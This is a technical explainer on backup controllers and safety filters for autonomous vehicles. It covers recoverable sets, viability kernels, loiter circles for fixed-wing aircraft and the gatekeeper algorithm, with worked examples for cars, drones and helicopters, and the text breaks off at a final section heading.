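# Backup controllers for autonomous vehicles: keeping a verified fallback manoeuvre available

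## Why a vehicle needs a fallback at every moment

A backup controller is a simple control rule that brings a vehicle into a condition where it can stay safe indefinitely. A car usually stops, a small drone hovers, and a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, can fly a loiter circle. Engineers pair the backup controller with a more capable but less trusted source of commands, such as a neural network or a human pilot, which steers nearly all the time. The vehicle follows those commands only while it still has a complete, checked manoeuvre that reaches the safe condition. Aviation engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, and roboticists more often call it a safety filter.

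A vehicle needs a fallback at every moment because it cannot stop instantly. A car driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with brakes that can slow it by 6 m/s² needs about 33 m to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, 400/12). If a wall blocks the whole road 25 m ahead, the car has not yet touched anything or broken any rule, but it will hit the wall about 1.7 seconds later at 10 m/s, even if it brakes immediately. To avoid the crash, it had to start braking about 0.4 seconds earlier, when the wall was 33 m away.

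A planner that looks ahead can still crash if its horizon is too short. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 25 m from a wall, a planner that checks only one second ahead would approve holding that speed, because the car would still be 5 m short of the wall. By then it would be too close to stop. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) may have run into this problem with a simulated racing car in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*. Their planner tries many random control sequences over a short horizon and rejects any that could leave the track under bounded disturbances. It crashed in 26 of 540 runs, against 141 for a version that ignored disturbances. In 25 of the 26, the car started so close to the edge that the planner never found a safe command. In the other, they suspect the planner drove the car into a state where a violation was unavoidable but lay beyond the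 horizon. One crash is weak evidence, but the wall example shows the same problem without a simulation.

### The vocabulary

The *state* x of a vehicle is the list of numbers that, together with the future commands, determines its future motion. For the car, these are the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The *control input* u is whatever the controller can command, here the acceleration. A model ẋ = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes; for the car, d falls at the rate v and v changes at the rate u. The *input limits* confine u to a set U, here the range from −6 m/s² to the maximum acceleration the engine can deliver. If braking were unlimited, the car could stop anywhere and there would be no need to keep a fallback available.

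The *safe set* C holds all states that break no constraint at the moment. A function h measures the margin, and for the wall h(x) is simply d:

$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe set" in this sense. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the same set the constraint set and uses "safe set" for a smaller set, inside which the system stays safe over time.

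A set A is *forward invariant* under a given controller if the vehicle, once inside, never leaves:

$$x(0) \in A \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in A \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0$$

The car's safe set is not forward invariant under any controller that the brakes allow, because it includes the state "25 m away at 20 m/s", from which the car will leave the set. Forward invariance is a property of a set and a controller together, so asking whether a set is invariant only makes sense once the controller is specified.

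Write φ(t, x) for the state that the vehicle reaches after t seconds if it starts at x and the backup controller steers. A *backup set* S₀ is a part of the safe set that is forward invariant under the backup controller:

$$S_0 \subseteq C, \qquad x \in S_0 \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(t,x) \in S_0 \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0$$

For the car it consists of the states in which the car stands short of the wall with its brakes on. The *recoverable set* R then contains every state from which the backup controller reaches the backup set within the time allowed, the backup horizon T_B, without leaving the safe set on the way:

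$$R = \{x \in C : \varphi(t,x) \in C \ \text{ for all } t \in [0,T_B], \ \ \varphi(T_B,x) \in S_0\}$$

If the backup controller brakes at the full 6 m/s², the car is recoverable when d is at least v²/12 and the backup horizon T_B is long enough for it to stop. With a three-second horizon, the car must be travelling at 18 m/s or less to be recoverable. At 20 m/s it is outside the recoverable set even with a kilometre of empty road ahead.

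### The viability kernel and the states already lost

A different backup controller would give a different recoverable set. Over all possible controllers there is a largest set of states from which safety can last, the *viability kernel*:

$$V = \{x \in C : \text{some input within } U \text{ keeps } x(t) \in C \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

Hobbs and colleagues work out the kernel exactly for a vehicle that approaches a wall in a straight line. With the numbers used here, its boundary is d = v²/12, so a car 25 m from the wall may travel at no more than about 17 m/s. In this case, full braking recovers every state in the kernel, given time. A gentler backup controller that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s. At that speed, it would treat every distance between 33 m and 67 m as lost, although harder braking would still work. Designers accept some of this loss in exchange for a manoeuvre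 they can check.

From a state in the safe set but outside the kernel, a vehicle will eventually leave the safe set whatever it does. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* gives such states the name used in robotics and defines them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. The definition covers both moving and fixed obstacles. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a wingman aircraft that must stay 30 m from its leader can be just outside that distance but already moving too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

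LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* shows that this region grows with the square of the speed, so a car that needs 33 m to stop from 20 m/s needs 133 m from 40 m/s. The region's shape is harder to picture in two or three dimensions. A car can swerve around a small obstacle, which shrinks the region. A small aeroplane that flies into a network of caves may be unable to avoid a crash from anywhere inside. The region then includes the caves and the airspace from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid the entrance.

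If the kernel were known, a vehicle could do anything inside it and correct itself only at the boundary, but the kernel is hard to compute. The most general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, lays a grid over all possible states and computes for each grid point how close to a violation the vehicle must come even under the best control. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 101 points per variable, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) counts 10,201 points for two variables, more than 10⁸ for four, and more than 10¹² for six. With six variables, storing a single number at each point takes several terabytes. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables. A car whose tyres can slip already needs six: two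 for position, and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn.

Gould and colleagues needed over 38 hours on a powerful workstation to run the grid computation for a three-variable car model on one fixed track. Their six-variable model took more than 115 hours, even on a coarser grid. The controller that used this result crashed before finishing three laps because the values it interpolated between the coarse grid points were too imprecise. A kernel computed at finite resolution may also include unsafe states, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025).

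Approximate methods can handle much larger problems. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) applies a sampling method to a pursuit game among fifteen vehicles with 45 state variables, where a grid would need about 10⁹⁰ cells. No grid solution exists at that size for comparison, so the error is hard to judge, which is a problem because the kernel was meant to provide a guarantee. A kernel is also valid only for the obstacles used to compute it, so a vehicle that discovers its surroundings as it drives would have to restart the computation with each discovery.

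### One stored plan

Checking a single state takes far less computation than mapping all of them. The computer simulates the backup controller from that state for a few seconds and tests whether the vehicle stays in the safe set and ends in the backup set. The vehicle always stores one plan that ends in safety, called the *committed trajectory*. Several times a second, the computer builds a *candidate trajectory*, which follows the ordinary planner's *nominal plan* for a stretch and then the *fallback manoeuvre* into the backup set. If the candidate passes the check, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or if the computation does not finish in time, the vehicle keeps following the stored plan, and it carries out the fallback manoeuvre in that plan if no later candidate passes. In *gatekeeper*, Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2024) use this rule and prove, under stated assumptions about sensing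 and tracking, that a check over a few seconds then guarantees safety for all later time.

In the wall example, the computer checks at 40 m whether the car can continue at 20 m/s for another quarter of a second, then brake fully and still stop in time. Braking would begin at 35 m and the car would stop 1.7 m short of the wall, so this candidate passes and becomes the committed trajectory. At 35 m, the computer checks the same manoeuvre again. Braking would now begin at 30 m, which is too late, so the new candidate fails. The car keeps the committed trajectory, brakes immediately, and stops 1.7 m short of the wall. This method does not require computing the viability kernel, and the planner that proposes driving on does not need to account for walls.

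### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a fallback comes partly from software engineering. In the 1990s Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute worked on a problem in factories and defence systems, where engineers were afraid to upgrade control software that worked. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had halted production. The standard protection, several computers that vote, did not solve the problem. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the others outvote them, and upgrading a majority lets a bug in the new software through.

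The Simplex architecture lets a new controller run the plant while a trusted safety controller stands by. It divides the plant's states into operational states, mishap states, in which damage occurs, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the distance across the hazardous states. In one demonstration, audience members could insert any bug they liked into a program that balanced an inverted pendulum, and control got no worse than before. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the scheme to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

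Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that has two sorting routines, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The program runs the fast routine under a timer, checks that its output is in order, and falls back on the slow one if the check fails or the time runs out. In control, often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct, but Sha argues that it is enough to establish that the simple controller can still handle the state after the command. In the Boeing 777, for example, the normal flight controller is new and complex, and the secondary one derives from the well-understood control laws of the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

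Classical Simplex requires engineers to verify the simple controller beforehand. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof, which makes Simplex very similar to the stored plan described above.

The other source is model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly optimises a plan over a finite horizon, carries out the first part and plans again. A plan that looks fine up to its horizon can lead to a state from which no acceptable plan exists, so control theorists restricted where each plan may end. According to *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability* (Chen and Allgöwer, 1998), early versions required the plan to end exactly at the target state, a requirement that a computer can only approximately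 satisfy for nonlinear systems. In 1993, Michalska and Mayne relaxed this to a region around the target, where a simple local controller took over. Chen and Allgöwer kept the region but never switched to the local controller, which they used only in their analysis to show that each plan could continue safely past its end.

*Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) calls the resulting property *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step. After the vehicle carries out the first step of its plan, the rest remains valid, and the plan can be extended by one step because some input keeps the vehicle inside the plan's final region. Hobbs and colleagues identify that region with the backup set. In the vehicle version, the local controller must also work in practice, because the vehicle will eventually have to use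 it.

### What the approach does not promise

Hobbs and colleagues state plainly that a guarantee derived from a model lapses when the real system departs significantly from that model. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² where the model assumes 6. The car that began to brake 35 m from the wall now needs 50 m to stop, and it hits the wall at about 11 m/s even though its committed trajectory was valid in the model. Margins can guard against such errors, but somebody has to choose their size.

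The guarantee also depends on sensing. Agrawal and colleagues assume that space the perception system marks as free really is free. If the car places the wall two metres too far away, the error exceeds the 1.7 m margin, and if it misses the wall, every candidate passes the check. Moving obstacles are harder still, because a safe outcome also depends on what others do. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* acknowledges that safety for all time is not possible in general, but achieves it in two special cases.

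The mathematics also relies on engineers to define the safe state. If they define any stationary car as safe, the check will allow a stop in the fast lane of a motorway as readily as one in front of a wall. Some vehicles in some surroundings have no suitable backup controller and backup set, which Agrawal and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. Even a good backup controller and set can cause unnecessary braking. If the driver at 35 m had meant to turn into a side road just before the wall, the check would still have braked the car, because it tested only a full stop on the straight road.

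## Choosing the safe state and the manoeuvre that reaches it

If the computer in the last example had also checked "take the side road, then stop", the car could have driven on. The choice of safe state and manoeuvre therefore affects both the vehicle's safety and how freely the planner can drive.

### Four tests

Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, define a backup set in a way that also works in changing surroundings, where the safe set C(t) and the backup set S₀(t) both depend on time. Their definition comes down to four tests:

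1. The backup set lies inside the safe set at every future time: S₀(t) ⊆ C(t).
2. A vehicle inside the backup set stays there as long as the backup controller steers.
3. The fallback manoeuvre brings the vehicle into the backup set within the backup horizon T_B.
4. The manoeuvre and the backup controller use only commands within the input limits U.

Engineers can usually prove in advance that a controller keeps the vehicle in the safe set and respects the input limits. The onboard computer has to check for every candidate trajectory that no obstacles intrude on the set and that the vehicle reaches it in time, because both depend on the situation.

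The third test rules out some ordinary-looking controllers. Many feedback rules shrink an error by the same fraction every second, so they approach the target without ever arriving. A drone that slows from 3 m/s in this way, with a time constant of 0.5 seconds, never quite stops, but it falls below 0.1 m/s after 1.7 seconds. Agrawal and colleagues exclude controllers that only approach the set, so for such a drone the set needs some thickness: "nearly stopped" works and "exactly stopped" does not. (Friction brakes do bring a car to exactly zero.)

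### Hovering and stopping

Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers*, treat a small quadrotor as safe once its speed is at most 0.1 m/s. Because a drone drifting at that speed could still leave its permitted box, their backup controller also pushes it back when it gets too close to the edge.

Agrawal and colleagues accept a trajectory for their quadrotor only if it ends at rest with zero control input, inside space that the camera has seen to be free. The end point must also be 0.2 m from the edge of that space, on top of the drone's own 0.15 m radius. They conclude that the drone can then hover indefinitely, but note in a footnote that this ignores battery life. Their drone can hover for only about 15 minutes, so strictly it can't stay in this state indefinitely, and a designer has to keep enough charge in reserve to land.

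A stopped car does better here, since its brakes hold it without using energy. A braking car reaches the backup set in a time equal to its initial speed divided by its deceleration, and it stays within the input limits as long as the model's tyre grip is accurate. Stopping is weakest on the first test, because other vehicles keep moving.

### Why a fixed-wing aircraft flies circles

A fixed-wing aircraft stalls below a minimum speed, so it cannot stop in the air and needs a motion it can repeat indefinitely as its safe state.

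*Real-Time Motion Planning for Agile Autonomous Vehicles* (Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron, 2002) describes candidates for the safe state called *trim trajectories*, in which the controls and the vehicle's speed, bank and rate of turn stay constant. For most ground and air vehicles, these trajectories are helices around a vertical axis, with circles and straight lines as special cases. A straight line eventually leaves any bounded area, and a climbing or descending helix eventually reaches an altitude limit, so the level circle is the remaining candidate.

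"Real-Time Motion Planning for Agile Autonomous Vehicles" describes a planner that grows a tree of trajectories towards randomly chosen points, with every branch ending in a state of equilibrium. The simulations cover a ground robot and a small helicopter, both of which can stop. A fixed-wing aircraft would enter a steady turn at the chosen point instead of hovering there. If nothing in the surroundings moves, the planner can check that the end state is free of collisions for all time. With moving obstacles, it may check only the next τ seconds. The vehicle then has at least τ seconds to find another plan, but there is no guarantee that one exists, so such an end state does not qualify as a backup set.

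In 2002 Schouwenaars, Feron and How had a planner compute a separate "rescue path" at each step, for rovers and helicopters that can stop. *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees* (Schouwenaars, How and Feron, 2004) extended the idea to aircraft. It required every plan to end in a "basis state", a state or motion that the vehicle can maintain indefinitely without violating any constraint. For an aircraft this was a loiter circle, clear of obstacles and inside the area the aircraft could already see, and the optimiser chose whether to circle left or right.

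The rule was tested in simulation on a hypothetical aircraft that flies at 2 to 4 m/s, turns at up to 30° per second, sees 30 m and plans six seconds ahead. In an open corridor, the aircraft reached its goal in 28 seconds. The corridor was then blocked to make a dead end too narrow to turn round in. Without the loiter condition, the aircraft flew in and crashed after 17 seconds. With it, the aircraft took another route and reached its goal in 33 seconds. When the dead end was wide enough for a U-turn, the aircraft flew in and circled safely without reaching its goal.

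Their planner checks the circle only at sample points, so it can miss an obstacle that lies between them. The tightest circle at 4 m/s has a radius of 7.6 m, so the eight points they used lie almost 6 m apart. For obstacles 3 m wide, their formula gives a minimum of 16 points. A corner of a wide obstacle can still cross the arc between two points, so the planner also enlarges every obstacle by a margin that shrinks as the number of points grows.

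### How big the circle is

In a banked turn the wings' lift L tilts by the bank angle φ. Its vertical part carries the weight and its horizontal part bends the path into a circle of radius R:

$$L\cos\varphi = mg, \qquad L\sin\varphi = \frac{mV^2}{R}$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the radius, and the first alone gives the load factor n, the ratio of lift to weight:

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\varphi}, \qquad n = \frac{L}{mg} = \frac{1}{\cos\varphi}$$

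A drone flying at 25 m/s with 30° of bank circles with a radius of about 110 m, and its wings carry 1.15 times its weight. A steeper bank tightens the circle but requires more lift. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so the stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. A drone that stalls at 18 m/s in level flight would stall at about 25.5 m/s in a 60° turn, so it could not fly that turn at 25 m/s.

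| Bank angle | Load factor | Radius in still air at 25 m/s | Radius of a circle fixed to the ground, 8 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1.06 | 175 m | 305 m |
| 30° | 1.15 | 110 m | 192 m |
| 45° | 1.41 | 64 m | 111 m |
| 60° | 2.00 | 37 m | 64 m |

The last column matters because the formula describes a circle relative to the air. In an 8 m/s wind, a drone that holds a 30° bank takes 28 seconds per lap and finishes each lap about 220 m downwind of where it started. Any region fixed to the ground around that circle fails the second test within a lap or two.

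To stay over one spot, the autopilot has to vary the bank. The turn is hardest where the drone flies directly downwind, because it crosses the ground at 25 + 8 = 33 m/s and still has to follow the curve. If 30° is the most bank the designer allows, the radius has to be

$$R = \frac{(V+W)^2}{g\tan\varphi} = \frac{33^2}{9.81 \times 0.577} \approx 192 \text{ m}$$

where W is the wind speed. On the upwind side the ground speed drops to 17 m/s and about 9° of bank is enough.

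The drone also needs time to roll into the turn. At 15° per second it takes two seconds to reach a 30° bank, and in still air it flies 50 m in that time. Treating those 50 m as straight flight slightly overestimates the distance needed ahead, because the path begins to curve as soon as the wings tilt, so the assumption is safe for a wall ahead. A drone that starts a right-hand loiter then needs 50 + 110 = 160 m ahead and two radii, about 220 m, to its right. In the 8 m/s wind this grows to 66 + 192 = 258 m ahead and 385 m to the right. To its left it needs only its wingspan and an allowance for tracking error.

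When several aircraft loiter at once, their circles must be kept apart. Garg and Panagou (2018), in *Hybrid Planning and Control for Multiple Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Input Constraints*, have each aircraft loiter around its own goal and assume that any two goals are further apart than two loiter radii plus the aircraft's detection range, so circling aircraft never come into conflict. Two of the 25 m/s drones with a detection range of 200 m would need the centres of their circles to be more than 420 m apart, even in still air.

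### A proof for the circle

van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, proved that a loiter circle can serve as a backup set for a fixed-wing model with eight state variables. The aircraft has to stay on one side of a geofence, a virtual boundary that in their example is a straight line. The backup controller flies a level turn at constant bank. With h for the distance to the fence, **n**_g for the unit vector that points away from the fence into the permitted airspace, and **n**(ψ) for the unit vector that points from an aircraft with heading ψ to the centre of its turn, the backup set contains the states in steady turning flight with

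$$h + R\,\big(\mathbf{n}_g\cdot\mathbf{n}(\psi) - 1\big) - c \;\ge\; 0$$

where c is a fixed margin. The condition means that the centre of the circle is at least R + c from the fence. An aircraft that flies parallel to the fence and turns away from it needs only the margin c. One that flies straight at the fence needs R + c, and one that flies parallel and turns towards it needs 2R + c.

In the steady turn, the bank, pitch, altitude, roll rate and load factor all stay constant while the heading changes at the rate V/R. The aircraft circles a fixed centre, so the left side of the inequality never changes. An aircraft that satisfies the condition once therefore satisfies it from then on, and because R times the bracket is never positive, it also stays on the permitted side of the fence.

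The example used a speed of 200 m/s and a bank angle of 45°, which give a turn radius of about 4.1 km. The load factor of 1.41 is well inside the model's command range of −1 to 4, and the roll-rate command can reach 90° per second in either direction, so the fourth test is easy to pass. The printed formula works for a right-hand turn. The simulated aircraft banks left, which makes R negative, so the formula must subtract the absolute value of R.

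The result has two larger gaps. The model contains no wind, and in a steady wind the centre would move. The proved set is also infinitely thin, since it requires exactly 45° of bank and exactly the right altitude, and a controller that only approaches these values never reaches the set. In practice, van Wijk and colleagues suggest using a neighbourhood with a tolerance on each variable, but their proof does not extend to it. This neighbourhood need not be invariant, because an aircraft at the edge of its bank tolerance that is still rolling outwards leaves it at once. A common remedy is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the controller always reduces. An aircraft that starts below a chosen level of this function then stays below it.

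### A safe state that moves

Hovering is not a safe state near a wildfire, because the fire can spread to the helicopter. Agrawal and colleagues simulate a helicopter that maps a fire by following its edge at a distance of 100 m, and assume that the fire spreads at no more than 8 km/h (2.2 m/s). At that speed, the fire could reach a hovering helicopter in 45 seconds. Their backup controller flies the helicopter directly away from the fire, faster than the fire can spread, and the backup set is a region that moves outwards.

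The paper's simple example has a circular fire that spreads at no more than 2 m/s. When the helicopter measures the fire's radius, a reference point starts 1 m outside the edge and moves outwards at 2 m/s. The backup set holds the states within one unit of that point in position and velocity combined. In the worst case, the set touches the fire but never enters it, so it passes the first test with no margin. The paper describes the reference as faster than the fire, but its speed equals the fire's assumed maximum. A slightly higher speed would give a margin that grows with time.

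In a 50-minute simulation around a fire that began with a 16 km perimeter, the ordinary planner took the helicopter 32 m into the fire. With flying away kept available as a fallback, the helicopter never came closer than 49 m to the fire and averaged 14.9 m/s against a target of 15 m/s. Another planner, FASTER, looked ahead only over a finite horizon and did not require a lasting safe state at the end. It kept the helicopter out of the flames but flew it into a pocket of the fire front, where the fire surrounded it. These results come from a single simulated fire, and flying away requires an open route, which a ridge or a second fire behind the helicopter would block.

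### Joining a path that is already verified

A backup set can also be a path. Agrawal and Panagou simulate a leader and its followers flying through 24 engagement zones, regions in which a weapon could reach an aircraft. Whether a position is dangerous depends on the aircraft's heading, so the zones are hard to handle with formulas. A slow planner finds the leader a safe path beforehand, taking about 13 seconds. The followers fly at an offset from the leader and have no precomputed path of their own.

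Each follower uses the leader's path as its backup set. From the point where a follower would abandon its own plan, the computer generates the shortest routes within the turning limit (Dubins paths, which consist of arcs and straight lines) to several points on the leader's path. It discards the unsafe routes and picks the shortest of the rest. Once on the leader's path, the follower repeats the leader's commands from that point on. These commands were within the leader's input limits, so they are also within those of an identical follower, and in a model without disturbances they keep the follower on the path.

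None of the aircraft entered a zone. Two other methods, a control-barrier-function filter and a general trajectory optimiser, produced violations. The computation for the whole flight took 3.6 seconds, compared with 9.5 for the filter and 303 for the optimiser.

The first two tests hold only with qualifications. "For all future time" is true only if the leader's path ends somewhere the aircraft can stay, such as a loiter circle. Agrawal and Panagou also leave out collisions between the aircraft, and a follower that joins the leader's path may hit the leader or another follower.

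### What a poor manoeuvre costs

The backup set can be tiny. Singletary and colleagues point out that its size has almost no effect on performance, because the vehicle may go anywhere from which the manoeuvre still reaches the set. The choice of manoeuvre matters much more. If the 25 m/s drone flies along a valley with a cliff 150 m to its right and open air to its left, a right-hand loiter needs 220 m and hits the cliff, while a left-hand one is clear. With a backup controller that can only turn right, the drone would be outside its recoverable set there. Every candidate trajectory into that part of the valley therefore fails the check, and the drone turns back even though a left-hand loiter would have kept it safe.

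Schouwenaars and colleagues suggest recovering space by allowing the fallback harsher control than the ordinary plan. A helicopter can then fly faster in normal operation, because the check can assume an aggressive braking sequence that the planner's own limits rule out. They point out, however, that if the planner later finds no new plan within those gentler limits, the vehicle has to carry out the stored harsh manoeuvre.

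Singletary and colleagues instead add a manoeuvre before the stop. Their *time-varying backup controller* follows a chosen manoeuvre for a time T_M, blends into the backup controller over a short interval, and then stops the vehicle as before. In their example, a heavy lorry must keep far behind lighter cars if its only fallback is to brake, but it can follow much more closely if the next lane is empty and its fallback can begin with a lane change.

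Whether a lane change needs less distance than braking to a stop depends on speed. Moving a car 3.5 m sideways into the next lane with a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² takes 1.9 seconds, during which the car travels 37 m at 20 m/s and 75 m at 40 m/s. Stopping takes 33 m at 20 m/s and 133 m at 40 m/s. Braking therefore needs slightly less distance at 20 m/s, while at 40 m/s the lane change needs little more than half the stopping distance, though the car must then have room to stop in the new lane.

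Adding a manoeuvre before the stop never shrinks the recoverable set, provided the computer may shorten the manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues prove this by shortening it to zero length, which leaves just the original stop, so any state from which stopping works is still recoverable. They state the theorem for a strictly larger set but prove only that the set is no smaller, and a useless manoeuvre would leave it unchanged. At each step, the onboard version tests only the full manoeuvre from the current state rather than searching over all lengths. If the test passes, it restarts the manoeuvre's clock; otherwise it lets the clock run on towards the stop.

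A vehicle with several backup manoeuvres must commit to one, because averaging a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right would send a lorry straight into the car ahead. Singletary and colleagues propose changing manoeuvre only when the current one has run out and only the stopping part remains. The computer then tests the others in turn, one per time step to keep the computing load small, and the vehicle stops if none passes.

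They tried two manoeuvres on drones. "Carry on" holds the pilot's current command for a while before stopping, which suits a skilled pilot who wants to fly along the edge of the permitted space. It is also close to what the car at the side road needed. "Evade" moves the drone out of the way before stopping, which suits a pilot who reacts too late. In simulation, two drones heading for each other came to a standstill face to face when stopping was their only fallback, but got past each other when one evaded and the other carried on. They repeated the encounter with two real quadrotors, each running the check 100 times a second on a small microcontroller. The evading drone moved sideways instead of up to keep its downwash off the other. Each drone had to know the other's position and current manoeuvre, so the method as tested depends on aircraft sharing this information.

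## Building, checking and committing to a trajectory

Once engineers have chosen a backup set and a manoeuvre that reaches it, the onboard computer must still build complete trajectories and check them while the vehicle is moving. The *gatekeeper* algorithm does this with short simulations. It runs between the ordinary planner and the controller that steers the vehicle, and engineers can add it without changing either. Agrawal and colleagues posted a first version in 2022. Their 2024 journal paper also covers errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own state, and reports flights with a real drone.

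### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm works in rounds, typically one for each new batch of sensor data. Round k begins at time t_k and goes as follows:

1. The computer collects the latest nominal plan, which covers the next T_H seconds, and the latest map of the space known to be safe.
2. It works out a backup controller and a backup set that fit this map.
3. It picks a length T_S for the nominal stretch, beginning with the full T_H.
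4. It simulates the vehicle from its present state. The simulated vehicle follows the nominal plan for T_S seconds, and then the backup controller steers it for T_B seconds.
5. If the simulated vehicle stays in the known-safe space throughout and ends in the backup set, this candidate becomes the committed trajectory and the round ends.
6. If not, the computer repeats step 4 with a shorter T_S. If even the shortest one fails, the previous committed trajectory stays in force.

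In symbols, the simulated state p starts at the vehicle's actual state and moves under the command

$$u(t) = \begin{cases} \pi_T\big(p(t),\,p^{\text{nom}}(t)\big) & t_k \le t < t_k + T_S \\ \pi_B\big(t,\,p(t)\big) & t \ge t_k + T_S \end{cases}$$

where π_T is the tracking controller, which steers the vehicle along a given path, and π_B is the backup controller. With Ĉ_k(t) for the states that the map of round k shows as safe at time t, the candidate is *valid* if

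$$p(t) \in \hat C_k(t)\ \text{ for all } t \in [t_k,\; t_k+T_S+T_B], \qquad p(t_k+T_S+T_B) \in S_0(t_k+T_S+T_B)$$

Simulating the tracking controller matters because many planners use a crude model of the vehicle. A planner may produce a route with a right-angled corner that the aircraft cannot fly. The simulation gives the rounded path the aircraft would take, and the check applies to that path.

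The search needs little computation because T_S is its only unknown. Agrawal and colleagues try ten evenly spaced values, so a round needs at most ten simulations, and in their tests the median round took 3.4 ms. A drone at 25 m/s moves less than 10 cm in that time. If the computation took 200 ms, the drone would move 5 m before the result arrived, and the check would need an extra margin for that distance.

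### A drone 600 m from a boundary

Suppose a fixed-wing drone flies at 25 m/s straight towards an airspace boundary 600 m away, and its planner keeps proposing a straight path. For simplicity, the air is still and the drone banks instantly. The fallback is a loiter circle with a radius of 110 m, and every part of the circle must stay at least 20 m from the boundary, so the drone must begin its turn at least 130 m short of the boundary. The planning horizon is 10 s. Once a second, the computer tries nominal stretches of 10 s, 9 s and so on down to 1 s.

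In this simple case the simulation reduces to one line of arithmetic. At time t, a candidate with a nominal stretch T_S passes if

$$600 - 25\,(t + T_S) \;\ge\; 130, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad t + T_S \le 18.8 \text{ s}$$

Because the computer only tries whole seconds, the latest possible switch time is 18 s.

| Time | Distance to boundary | Longest nominal stretch that passes | Committed switch time |
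|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 600 m | 10 s | 10 s |
| 8 s | 400 m | 10 s | 18 s |
| 10 s | 350 m | 8 s | 18 s |
| 17 s | 175 m | 1 s | 18 s |
| 18 s | 150 m | none | 18 s (stored) |

At the start, the committed trajectory is to fly straight for ten seconds and then circle. The drone never flies that circle, because a second later the computer commits to a trajectory that switches at 11 s. The switch time stays ten seconds ahead of the drone until 8 s, when it reaches 18 s and stays there. At 10 s, the computer tries a ten-second straight stretch, which fails because the circle would cross the boundary by 10 m. A nine-second stretch also fails, because it would leave a gap of only 15 m. An eight-second stretch passes the check.

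At 18 s no candidate passes, because even one more second of straight flight would bring the circle within 15 m of the boundary. The drone therefore keeps following the trajectory that the computer stored at 17 s, which begins the turn now. The drone banks into its circle and comes no closer than 40 m to the boundary. This is 20 m more than the designer asked for, because the computer tries only whole seconds of straight flight.

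About seven seconds into the turn, the drone is flying parallel to the boundary. If the planner proposes a route along the boundary, the candidate "straight on for ten seconds, then circle" passes the check again, and the drone leaves the circle. If the planner still proposes only routes that cross it, the drone stays safe but can't make progress.

With the 50 m that a real drone needs to roll into the turn, the last switch time is 16 s.

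Storing the whole trajectory is more robust than storing only the time left until the switch to the backup controller. Kim and colleagues restate the algorithm for a nominal controller that is a fixed rule from state to command. Their version counts down the remaining time between searches and starts the backup controller at once if a search finds nothing. With an exact model and a fixed rule, the two versions behave alike, because the rest of the old stretch always passes the check again. They differ when the planner produces a new plan each round. Suppose a car on a narrow bridge has committed to driving on for four seconds and then pulling into a lay-by. If the planner's next proposal fails the check at every length, the stored trajectory still takes the car to the lay-by, but the countdown version would make it pull over on the bridge, an unchecked manoeuvre.

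### The four assumptions

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a vehicle that follows this rule stays safe for all time, provided that four things hold:

1. **Perception.** Every state that the map shows as safe at some time really is safe at that time. Later sensor data may add safe states to the map but never take any away.
2. **Planner.** There is always a nominal plan for the next T_H seconds. The plan may be unsafe, or impossible to fly.
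3. **Tracking controller.** On a trajectory that the vehicle can physically follow, the tracking error stays within a known bound, which depends on the initial error and the size of the disturbances. With no initial error and no disturbances, the vehicle stays exactly on the trajectory.
4. **Backup controller.** In each round there is a backup controller and a backup set that lies inside the safe set at all later times. The proof does not assume that the vehicle can reach this set, or that the way there is safe, because the simulation tests both.

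The perception assumption sounds as if nothing may move, but it allows movement as long as the map predicts the worst case. The circular fire in the previous section, which spreads at no more than 2 m/s, shows how. If the helicopter measures a radius of r_k at time t_k, the known-safe space at a later time t is everything further from the centre than

$$r_k + 2\,(t - t_k)$$

Suppose the fire's radius is 100 m at first and the map puts its edge at 120 m ten seconds later. If the helicopter measures 112 m then, the new prediction is 8 m smaller at every later time, so the update only adds safe space. In the original prediction, a point 130 m from the centre is safe for the first 15 seconds and unsafe afterwards. The assumption allows this change because it compares two maps' predictions for the same moment.

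### Why a few seconds of checking are enough

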